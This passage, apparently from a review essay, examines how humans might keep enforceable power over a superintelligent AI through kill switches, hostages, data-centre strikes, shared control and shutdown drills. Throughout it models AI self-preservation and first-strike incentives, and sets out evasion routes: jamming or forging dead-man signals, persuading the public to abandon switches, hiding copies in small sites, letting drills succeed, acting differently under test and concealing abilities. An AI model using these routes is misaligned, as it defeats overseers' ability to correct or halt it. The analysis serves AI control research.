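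The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent for an automatic penalty. A participant could complain of serious violations to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty for a far stronger party should allow such an override. An override would let humans stop a disastrous false alarm, but it would also give the offender somebody to threaten or persuade.

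The harm from false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a more certain response to a breach. In the earlier example, keeping the agreement was worth 60 to the stronger party, and no hostage could restrain it if the gain from a breach exceeded 60p/q, where p is the chance of losing the hostage after a breach and q is the chance of losing it without one. If human holders would destroy the hostage after half of all breaches, and by mistake 1 percent of the time, the limit is 3,000. An automatic trigger that caught 95 percent of breaches but had a 5 percent chance of going off by mistake would lower the limit to 1,140.

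A trigger also depends on its sensors, which the AI would have reason to blind. Patell and Guest note that jamming a signal is often easier than forging a message that passes a security check. This supports combining automatic degradation with Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's dead-man switch. If the assets survive only as long as a valid all-clear keeps arriving, an AI gains nothing by jamming the signal and has to forge it. The drawback is that a broken transmitter may look like a breach.

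An AI might also move its future work to a system with no trigger attached. Patell and Guest raise this problem for the United States, which could train new AIs outside the arrangement. They suggest that building such a system could itself set off the penalty, though they consider this much more speculative. This remedy would be even harder to apply to an AI that can copy itself.

Patell and Guest's active shields, an idea that goes back to Drexler in 1987, are weapons with built-in limits on attack, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. They protect the rival by making one kind of breach impossible, but give it nothing to use against their owner. An AI could accept similar limits on its robots or drones, which might stop working outside an agreed area.

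A rule about location is simpler than a rule about self-defence because the machine only has to work out where it is, not who started a fight. Patell and Guest warn that in negotiations over the more complex rules, each side would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fool. Humans negotiating with a superintelligence would struggle to notice this. Shields would also have to cover most of the superintelligence's dangerous equipment, and it might invent weapons that no one had thought to include, or cause harm without weapons.

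### Weapons against data centres

Humans might also keep the power to destroy the data centers an AI runs in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stand-off between states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that rests partly on this power. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals sabotage the project. Since each state expects this sabotage, none should try to build such an AI.

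The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in an AI's training, then move on to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, if at all. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical, because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

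They take the ABM Treaty as a precedent and suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. They also suggest that states build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that an attack would kill fewer people and spare ordinary services. They briefly mention joint off-switches. A state that left one in place would give its rivals a retained means in the fullest sense.

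MAIM works by stopping a breach rather than punishing it as nuclear retaliation does, so a state must recognise a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that states could do this reliably. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress may come from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, needed much less infrastructure than leading American models and seems to have surprised American officials. Progress may also be too fast to follow, or spread across too many laboratories. The spying needed to monitor rivals could itself cause a crisis, especially because it is hard to distinguish from stealing their secrets.

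Arnold worries that a state may miss the decisive breakthrough, or that it may attack a rival that was only expanding its cloud services. If each side fears that the other will attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. Besides inspections, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems might one day examine a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its code. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. How strong the objection is depends on how someone would build a superintelligence. Rivals would have a fair chance of noticing if it took months of work in enormous data centres, but MAIM would offer little protection if a small team could do it in days with a new algorithm. Arnold wants to keep the scheme but improve it by tracking more indicators and setting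 clear thresholds for action.

MAIM is meant to prevent a superintelligence from arising under one state's control, so it barely addresses how to restrain one that already exists. But a superintelligence could borrow the idea by keeping its data centres above ground and within range of human missiles. States may be unable to fortify their data centres at a tolerable cost today, but a superintelligence might find it easy to fortify its own, so leaving them exposed would more clearly be a choice.

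Missiles would still miss any copy stored at an unknown site. Humans would also need launch systems that the AI could not hack, and might have to destroy computers that they themselves depend on.

Such a weapon might also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an advanced AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If humans and the AI were vulnerable to each other, the result could be all-out war, and attempts to keep the AI under control might cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, think the argument applies even if the mutual vulnerability is brief.

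Schelling's argument about first strikes gives some support to this fear. If a human weapon could destroy every copy of an AI and leave it unable to respond, the AI would have a strong reason to attack first. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's backups might reduce that pressure, and so might a hostage whose loss the AI could survive. Reaching every copy makes a halt more reliable, but it conflicts with leaving the AI secure enough to safely wait.

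Totschnig's warning applies most directly to a weapon that humans impose on an AI about as strong as they are. A superintelligence that could safely remove the weapon but chose not to would presumably fear it less. But humans might impose the weapon before the AI could remove it, and learn only later, if at all, that it had gained that ability. Until it did, the AI could be strong enough to fight humans while still fearing the weapon.

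### If the AI does not mind being switched off

A threat to destroy an AI works only if the AI wants to keep running. According to a standard argument, it would, because an AI can usually do more towards any goal while it is switched on. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown an AI's main goal. The developers would put the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). Any AI with dangerous abilities could leave the inner one fairly easily, and just outside it would be an off button. For example, the developers could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit to it would open the inner sandbox. An AI that gained free access to the internet could then shut itself down before doing anything else with that access. A less capable AI could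 not get out, so it would do the useful work its developers had given it as a second goal. Alternatively, the developers could promise to shut it down as a reward for good work.

Shutdown could therefore halt such an AI but not punish it. If the AI is indifferent to shutdown, L is zero. If it wants to be shut down, L is negative, and promising to shut it down after any breach would reward it for the breach. The more reliable the human response, the stronger its temptation to commit a breach. Humans could instead threaten to keep it running, but only until it could reach the shutdown button by itself.

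Conitzer presents the proposal as a failsafe to use alongside other methods and describes several ways it could go wrong. The AI might delay its shutdown while it arranged the world to make the shutdown more certain to succeed, or create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. Developers might respond to each shutdown by making the inner sandbox harder to leave, until an AI with dangerous abilities could no longer get out. People might come to depend on an AI for their survival before it worked out how to switch itself off.

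Few AIs may have shutdown as a goal, but others might hardly mind it. An AI might expect a hidden copy or a successor to finish its work, or it might want something it could complete before humans were able to respond. Losing chips would probably matter to more kinds of AI than being switched off, because computing power is useful for so many purposes and a surviving copy would need it too. An AI with modest or nearly finished aims still might not miss them. To choose a good hostage, humans need to know something about what the AI wants. Asking it would not settle the matter, since an AI planning a breach could name something it was happy to lose.

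### Keeping several means at once

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that if safety measures overlap, no single one has to work perfectly. If two measures each have an 80 percent chance of stopping a breach and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent. Overlap also makes false alarms more likely. If each measure has a 5 percent chance of going off by mistake, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

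These safeguards could fail independently or together, depending on how the AI attacks them. Guards at a data centre can act even if the AI jams every radio signal, and a dead-man switch can work after the AI has killed the guards. But misleading the people in charge could defeat both at once, because the guards would stay at their posts and the operators would keep sending the all-clear. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suspect that the easiest way for an AI to escape their kill switch would be to convince the public to give up the switch. The same campaign could persuade people to sell the AI its own chip factories and send the guards home.

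## Why a superintelligence might accept or refuse vulnerability

A superintelligence might talk humans out of their safeguards, and it could remove many of the safeguards itself, so it would need a reason to leave them in place. One possible reason is concern for people. Even an AI without that concern might gain from making a promise that people could enforce, at least while they could still stop it.

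### Avoiding an early halt

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger AIs because he thinks a conflict with them would be as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. His argument therefore applies to a superintelligence mainly in the period when it was still weak enough for humans to stop.

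Goldstein expects humans and AIs to find a peaceful settlement unusually hard to keep. AIs improve as developers give them more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may begin to improve themselves. Humans who foresee this, like the declining state in Fearon's model, cannot count on an AI to honour the settlement once it becomes more capable. Sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous, as rapid shifts in power are in Powell's model.

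An AI in this position could gain by binding itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and an AI each get 5 if humans halt its development. If they let it continue, there will be 100 to divide, but the AI will be strong enough to leave them only 2. Humans therefore halt it, and both sides get 5. If the AI could bind itself to leave them 10, they would let it continue and it would get 90. Mohseni proves the general result in a two-period model. If the AI can commit in the first period to humans' share in the second, humans never halt it when continuing could make both sides better off.

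In one example, Mohseni varies how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it has. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, humans halt it wastefully in 65 percent of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.8 raises the figure to 86 percent, and it falls to zero only at a weight just above 0.995. The moderately caring AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose by letting it continue. The percentages depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that a fairly friendly AI may need a binding promise at least as much as an indifferent one.

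Deliberate vulnerability could make an AI's promise binding, but the AI's reason for accepting vulnerability would not last. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the AI, because the AI would have more bargaining power over the terms of a later device. Once humans can no longer halt it, an AI that accepted vulnerability only to avoid being halted would have no reason to remain vulnerable. The early promise would then help humans only if the AI could not easily undo it or had found another reason to keep it.

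### How much harm humans must be able to do

Mohseni gives a condition for how much power humans need over an AI that does not care about them. Let x be the share of all resources that humans need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. Output here means whatever the AI produces toward its own goal. Let γ be the loss that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI will leave humans as well off as before only if

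x < 1 − θ + γ

If the AI leaves humans the share x and they cooperate, it keeps 1 − x of its potential output. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It will therefore agree only if 1 − x is more than θ − γ.

An AI that would lose half its output without human help has a θ of 0.5, so it would give up to half of the resources to keep that help even if humans could not harm it. An AI that needs no help has a θ of 1, and humans then depend entirely on γ, which has to be greater than x.

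Suppose humans need a share of 0.2 and θ is 1. If they can do damage of 3 to an AI whose output is 10, γ is 0.3, which is enough. If the AI's output grows to 100 but the damage they can do stays at 3, γ falls to 0.03, which is far too little.

Even when the condition holds, humans may not get what they need. The AI would prefer a deal that meets those needs to no deal, but a skilled bargainer may be able to offer less. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions in which humans could not harm the AI and it did not care about them. In 62 percent of the combinations, a deal could leave both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 percent.

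An AI could keep γ high as it grew by leaving a fixed share of its assets, such as its chips, at risk. To hold γ at 0.3 while its output rose from 10 to 100, it would have to let the damage humans could do rise from 3 to 30.

Humans might also come to need less. If new technology let them live as well as before on a share of 0.02, the old damage of 3 would still be sufficient. Mohseni accepts that technology can reduce what people need, but says they will always need some land, food and energy.

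An uncaring AI with a θ of 1 gets nothing in return for the share it leaves to humans. If that share is a fifth, the AI gives up 2 when its potential output is 10 and 20 when its potential output is 100. It would keep this output if it ended its vulnerability, so its incentive to do so grows with its abilities. Humans' power to harm the AI therefore gives it a reason to remove that power as well as a reason to treat them well. Mohseni points out that such an AI would be better off if there were no humans at all.

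Mohseni still advises humans to preserve their ability to harm an AI's interests, since they will have no other leverage over an AI that neither cares about them nor needs them. Otherwise, they can only hope that such an AI will leave them alone. It might if it could get everything it wanted without touching anything people use, but an AI with open-ended goals would probably want the land and energy too.

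### An AI that is unsure what people want

An AI might also leave humans an off switch because they could stop it from making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person stops only harmful actions, letting them decide is never worse for the robot than acting at once, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the person.

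For example, suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6, because the judge allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, and a stopped action is worth 0. If the judge makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 as long as the judge errs less than 40 percent of the time.

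That 40 percent is also the chance that the AI would do harm by acting at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an AI should defer to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. An AI that learned more about people would have less reason to defer. If it became 99 percent sure that an action was good, it would benefit from deferring only to a judge who erred less than 1 percent of the time.

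Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would probably misuse the switch. A superintelligence might come to see adults in much the same way.

Developers could try to prevent this by making the AI less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. A superintelligence would have many other sources of information, so it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

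Conitzer raises the more practical objection that the approach works well only if humans can judge whether to shut the AI down and are willing to act on their judgment. They may be unable to assess a very advanced AI, or reluctant to give up what it does for them. If they never used the off switch, waiting would be worth 2 in the example, the same as acting at once, and the AI would have no reason to either keep the switch or disable it.

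The larger limitation is that the robot in the game wants only what the person wants, so it loses nothing when the person rightly stops it. Mohseni considers an AI with a goal of its own that human correction would interfere with. The more likely humans are to correct this AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept correction. Suppose that humans value control and consumption equally and that the AI's goal is fully satisfied. The AI must then give human welfare a weight of at least 0.17 if there is a 10 percent chance that humans will use their control to correct it, and at least 0.5 if the chance is 50 percent.

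The two models are compatible. An AI that cares about people but doubts its own judgment has good reason to keep the off switch, which an AI that doesn't care about people lacks. But even the caring AI would only want people's judgment before it acted, so it would have no need to put its chips or data at risk as a penalty for acting wrongly.

### What humans could offer in return

A superintelligence that neither feared humans nor doubted itself might still want to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law gives humans and advanced AIs little chance to trade, because it treats an AI as its developer's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40 percent, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. An AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason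 to act quickly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that threatening to punish AIs would do little to deter them under these rules, because an AI that already expects humans to switch it off has nothing more to lose. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might then provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the destroyed side could not sue. But courts could enforce small contracts, and the gains from billions of them might eventually be worth more to each side than defeating the other.

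Under the proposal, an AI would also have property that it could offer as a hostage. But the property would secure the AI's promises only while the AI valued trade with humans or humans could take the property away.

Salib and Goldstein think that AIs could keep trading with people for longer than many expect. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even if AIs became better than humans at everything, their time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do the less important work. Mohseni replies that people would have to contribute more than the resources needed to keep them as well off as before. If their help added 5 percent to an AI's output but they needed 20 percent of its resources, an AI that didn't care about them would do better without them. Mohseni cites American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

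Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about what a powerful AI would do if it wanted human products. Thompson imagines an AI that no government can punish, ruling people who cannot escape. It can take everything they have now, or tax them in every period and leave them enough to keep working.

Suppose a superintelligence could either take 100 now and 10 in each later period, or tax people 40 in every period. It would choose the tax if it valued the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because it has no natural lifespan. An AI that feared a rival or a sudden shutdown might be less patient.

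Thompson adds that such an AI might choose to limit its own power, as kings sometimes did to encourage their subjects to invest. It could promise a fixed tax rate or fair procedures before it took anything. Suppose people produce 100 when they fear that the AI will raise their taxes, and a 40 percent rate brings in 40. If a binding limit of 30 percent led them to produce 150, the AI would collect 45. But people would invest more only if they believed the limit would hold, and keeping some means of acting against the AI could give them a reason to believe it.

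This may be the best reason for a fully independent superintelligence to accept vulnerability, since it doesn't depend on fear, doubt or kindness. But it is a weak reason if human production is a small part of what the AI has. Suppose the AI's other activities brought in 1,000 each period. To gain the extra 5, it would have to expose itself to the people it taxes. If it could lose a whole period's output in an accident, even a 0.5 percent chance of that would wipe out the gain. The AI might instead offer a smaller hostage, such as a stock of goods that people could keep if it raised their taxes.

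Thompson also considers an AI with no long-term interest in people and a single opportunity to rob them. If people expect the robbery, they produce only what they need to survive, and the AI finds almost nothing to take. It can do better by paying for goods in advance. It then risks people keeping the payment and delivering nothing, although in Thompson's model they always deliver. The AI would accept this very modest vulnerability even if it neither feared people nor cared about them.

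### Accidents, blackmail, factions and rivals

An AI has more reason to remove an off switch if humans might use it by mistake. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates how much an AI would sacrifice to end this risk. The AI gets a reward of 1 for each period it runs, and it values the next period at 99 percent of the present one. If humans have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down each period, staying under their control is worth about 50. Freedom is worth 99, minus whatever the AI gives up to take control, so the AI would sacrifice up to about 49 to escape.

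If the chance of shutdown were 0.1 percent, the AI would give up only about 8 to take control. At one in 10,000, it would not take control even if that required no further sacrifice, because the model assumes that taking control loses it one period's work. Making accidental shutdowns rarer can therefore remove much of the temptation to rebel.

In the model, an attempt to take control always succeeds. To extend it, suppose that a failed attempt ends in shutdown and that the attempt has no other downside. If the chance of shutdown in each period were 1 percent, the AI would rebel if its chance of success were above 51 percent. If the chance of shutdown were 0.1 percent, its chance of success would have to be above 92 percent. A reliable means of halting the AI is therefore a stronger deterrent if humans rarely use it by mistake.

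An AI may worry more about deliberate misuse of an off switch than about accidents. Goldstein observes that agreeing to an off switch changes the balance of power between the two sides. He compares it to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the territory gains an advantage in the next conflict. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and whoever controls the switch can then demand further concessions.

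The leverage condition limits how much humans could demand. If θ is 1, the share of resources the AI would give up is at most the share of its output that humans can destroy. If they can destroy a quarter of its output, for example, it would give up at most a quarter of the resources to prevent this. An uncaring AI that had to satisfy people who needed a fifth of the resources would want to make just over a fifth of its output vulnerable. Humans would want a large margin, because the share they could destroy would shrink as the AI's output grew.

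Humans could promise not to take advantage of the switch, but the AI might not believe them. Salib and Goldstein note that humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting an AI's right not to be shut down as its abilities grow. An AI that makes itself vulnerable so that humans will trust its promises may therefore come to depend on a promise that humans cannot credibly make.

The AI would also be vulnerable to whichever humans controlled the switch. A group that seized the switch in a coup could give the AI orders or use it against other people. Mohseni models an elite of 5 percent of the population that controls something the AI needs. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ is above 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about its welfare. For everyone else to stay better off when θ is only 0.5, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.81. The gap arises because Mohseni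 assumes that everyone else bargains less effectively and would suffer more in a conflict. But it shows that a vulnerability meant to protect humanity might protect only the people who control it.

A friendly AI could reasonably refuse to hand this power to one faction, but a hostile AI could give the same reason for refusing. Humans should therefore be wary of an AI that objects to every arrangement they propose.

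Rival AIs might capture the switch too, or trick its holders into using it. They might also outgrow an AI that leaves resources to humans. In Mohseni's model of competition, AIs that keep more resources spread faster. If most AIs leave a fifth of their resources to humans, an AI that leaves nothing will spread unless its expected penalty is at least a fifth of its resources. Monitors that caught it 80 percent of the time and took half its resources would be enough, since its expected loss would be 40 percent. Without such monitors, a generous AI might have to stop leaving resources to humans or fall behind.

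This gives an AI a reason to accept vulnerability only if its rivals do too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Rivalry among AIs can also benefit humans. Thompson considers several powerful AIs that compete for what people produce. If people can leave an AI that takes too much, each AI has a reason to take less. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or one of them grows much stronger than the others.

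### Who should hold the means

From the AI's point of view, the company that built it is a poor choice to hold its off switch, because the company might profit from replacing it even if it has kept its word. A single government would have less interest in replacing the AI, but might want to use it against other countries.

Several holders could share control. Suppose that each of five holders would vote to use the means after 90 percent of breaches, and has a 5 percent chance of voting to use it without a breach, whether by mistake or on purpose. If they decide independently, the voting rule makes a large difference.

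| Rule | Used after a breach | Used without a breach | Holders the AI must disable | Holders a faction must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder decides alone | 90% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 23% | 5 | 1 |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 59% | Almost never | 1 | 5 |

A majority vote does well on every measure here, but only because the holders make their mistakes independently. A convincing forgery could fool all five at once, so it would help if they lived in different countries and relied on different sources of information. Voting also takes time, so one holder might have the power to pause the AI for an hour, while destroying it would require three votes. An AI should mind an occasional mistaken pause much less than being destroyed by mistake.

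Joint control also keeps competing groups from underbidding one another. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any one of several groups, they will keep offering it better terms until none of them gains anything from the deal. For example, if five countries each hosted some of an AI's chips and set their own terms, the AI could move its work to the country with the weakest safeguards. The countries would have to agree on common terms to keep their leverage.

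AIs could also hold the means, and they might notice a breach and respond much faster than humans. Mohseni warns against choosing monitors from the same population they monitor. In the earlier example, monitors caught an uncaring AI 80 percent of the time. If only caring AIs report violations and half the population is uncaring, the detection rate falls to 40 percent and the expected penalty to a fifth. That penalty only just offsets the advantage of leaving nothing to humans. If uncaring AIs become any more common, they take over the population. Human monitors would avoid this problem, but they would be slower and easier to deceive.

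An AI would be more willing to accept holders it trusted not to misuse their power. But it might prefer the holders it expected to manipulate. Humans could let it reject a few candidates, as lawyers can reject jurors, but not choose the rest.

### Whether either side would strike first

If people expect an off switch to stop working next year, they have to decide whether to use it this year. Goldstein points out that a rising power may foresee such a decision and attack first. An AI that was about to become safe from the switch might therefore strike, and each side's fear would make the other's more reasonable. The AI could have waited if it had been sure that humans would wait too.

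This danger should be smaller if the AI keeps itself meaningfully vulnerable as it grows more powerful, because humans then have less reason to act early. It would be smaller still if neither side could gain much from a surprise attack. If humans spread their means of harming the AI across many sites, the AI would find it harder to destroy them all in one attack. But if those means could destroy every copy of the AI, it would still have a reason to strike first.

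Disagreement about who would win is another cause of war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake and the winner would get the rest. If both sides think the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning, the AI expects to get 56 percent by fighting and humans expect 24 percent. That leaves 20 percent they could divide so that both do better than they expect to in a war. But if the AI puts its own chance at 70 percent and humans put theirs at 60 percent, they expect 56 and 48 percent. These add up to 104 percent, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

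Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because nobody has fought this kind of war and an AI's abilities are hard to measure. Many people may also assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools, and so overestimate their own chances of winning. Keeping a way to disable the AI would make peace more likely if both sides agreed on how well it worked, but it could make war more likely if humans trusted a switch that the AI knew how to bypass, because each side would expect to win.

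*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* argues that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose something by taking control. If the AI would gain or break even, humans who know this try to shut it down first. Vulnerability can help by giving the AI something to lose in a takeover. But humans also need a reason not to shut down an AI that is keeping its promises. The benefits it provides give them a reason. However, the more they depend on those benefits, the less believable their threat to shut it down becomes. Small penalties, such as shutting down a few racks of chips, would ease this problem.

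Small penalties also matter after fighting has begun. Goldstein shows with a simple game why two sides may fail to limit a war. Each gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies find restraint easier because both have cities and civilians to protect. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for its restraint.

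Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives a 1955 idea of Szilard's, in which the two sides would publish "price lists" for acts of war. Each human city might correspond to a cluster of AI computers. A superintelligence could choose to leave those clusters exposed, giving humans a proportionate response to a limited attack. The proposal is uncomfortable because it treats cities as hostages, much the way Kosygin objected to. It would also restrain the AI only if losing a cluster mattered to it about as much as losing a city matters to people, and humans would have trouble finding out whether it did.

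## How humans could check that the vulnerability is real

Even if an AI would mind losing its computers, humans would still need to know they could take them away. Asking the AI would not help, because one with a secret defence would give the same answer as one without. Before relying on a way to halt the AI, humans need evidence that it works now, that it reaches every copy that could continue a breach, and that the AI has no hidden defences or undeclared systems.

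A successful test can be good evidence that a switch works. It is much harder to show that no copy is out of reach and no defence is hidden, because a single exception would disprove the claim and even a thousand searches could miss it.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose humans are 95 percent sure that their means of halting the AI works, 80 percent sure that it reaches every copy and 70 percent sure that the AI has no hidden defence against it. If these doubts are independent, humans should be only about 53 percent sure that they can halt the AI. Holding a cluster of chips hostage requires slightly less verification. Humans don't have to find every copy of the AI, but they do need to know that it has no large secret stock of chips to replace the cluster.

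Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty between states. To be reassured about American AI, a rival would have to believe that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help destroy it, and that no other highly capable systems exist. Methods for examining the known systems are still in early development, and American developers may want to keep their designs secret. To rule out unknown systems, the rival might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the United States.

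Inspectors would also need to check the AI's inventions. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could contribute to technologies that are dangerous even without the AI. Similarly, a superintelligence's hidden defence might be a device it had invented that no inspector would recognise as a defence.

### What satellites could see

The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier task under the ABM Treaty. A nationwide missile defence needed large radars, which took years to build and stood in the open where satellites could photograph them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its missile defence work. The treaty did not restrict research, partly because neither side could have monitored the other's laboratories. Its ban on mobile systems made the permitted launchers easier to count.

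Even so, a country could see a radar without being able to prove what it was for. The United States found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk before it was finished, but Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. They took years to admit that it violated the treaty.

| | Missile defence radars | AI software | Chips, power supply and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large | Fits on a portable drive | Large data centres are easy to see, a few racks are not |
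| Time needed | Years to build | Minutes or hours to copy | Months or years for a large site |
| Movement | Fixed | Anywhere with a connection | Chips can move, buildings and power stations cannot |
| Purpose | Partly visible from position and direction | Not visible from outside | Hard to tell, because the same chips have many uses |

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive that a person could carry in a pocket. No satellite could find that drive, and a copy of the model could reach another continent without leaving any trace that humans would notice.

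But a stored copy can do nothing until it has chips and electricity. A large data centre needs a strong power connection and gives off a lot of heat, so humans have some chance of finding a copy running on a large scale. Small sites are harder to find. Suppose satellites and power records reveal any site that uses more than 10 megawatts. An AI that needs 100 megawatts could divide its work among 20 sites using 5 megawatts each, though it might run more slowly. If better algorithms halved the power it needed every year, after four years it could run at a single site without being detected.

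The promise not to interfere would also be harder to rely on. Each superpower could respond to interference by interfering with the other's satellites, and each would probably have noticed if its own had stopped sending usable pictures. A superintelligence might be able to alter the pictures before anyone saw them. Humans could inspect the buildings in person, which is slow but doesn't depend on a computer.

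### Shutdown drills

Humans could test the switch by trying to shut the AI down for an hour on some or all of its machines. If the AI keeps running on those machines, the switch has failed. But a successful shutdown may show only that the AI allowed it, since an AI that had secretly gained control of the switch would have reason to let every drill succeed.

Shutdown drills are informative only if the AI can't reliably tell them from real shutdowns. Suppose humans think there is a 30 percent chance that the AI controls the shutdown switch. If an AI that controlled the switch would let every drill succeed, the chance is still 30 percent after a hundred successful drills. If it would mistake one drill in ten for a real shutdown and resist, ten successful drills lower the chance to about 13 percent.

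Some current models seem to behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

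Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of similar cases from real use. Yet they respected the warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

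The study's explanation is that some models misjudged what the test measured. They respected the warning in 61 percent of the runs where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 23 percent of the runs where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In any case, a superintelligence would probably understand the purpose of a shutdown drill.

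A perfect test record doesn't prove that the vulnerability is real either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking problems and placed easier but forbidden targets nearby. An earlier model attacked the forbidden targets in 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test". OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with adversarial audits, in which other AI systems search for failures.

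Humans can make drills more informative by not announcing them and by checking the result without the AI's help. Technicians could pull the cables themselves and read the power use from a mechanical meter. That would show that the machines in the room had stopped, though a copy might still be running elsewhere.

Humans could also replay a past incident to test new safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face. Its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Using a recording prevents the AI from behaving better because it is being watched, but it doesn't show how a live AI might adapt to the new safeguards.

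Humans could also remove some devices and test their kill switches in a laboratory that the AI cannot reach. This would catch common faults but not rare ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines, each switch must fail no more than about once in 100,000 uses. To be 95 percent confident of that from testing alone, humans would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, or 300 for every machine. They would need other grounds for confidence, such as a design simple enough to understand completely.

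### Why a capable AI may hide its abilities

Humans also need to know what the AI could do to the switch. The AI may hide its abilities if showing them would get it halted. Mohseni works out when hiding them is worthwhile.

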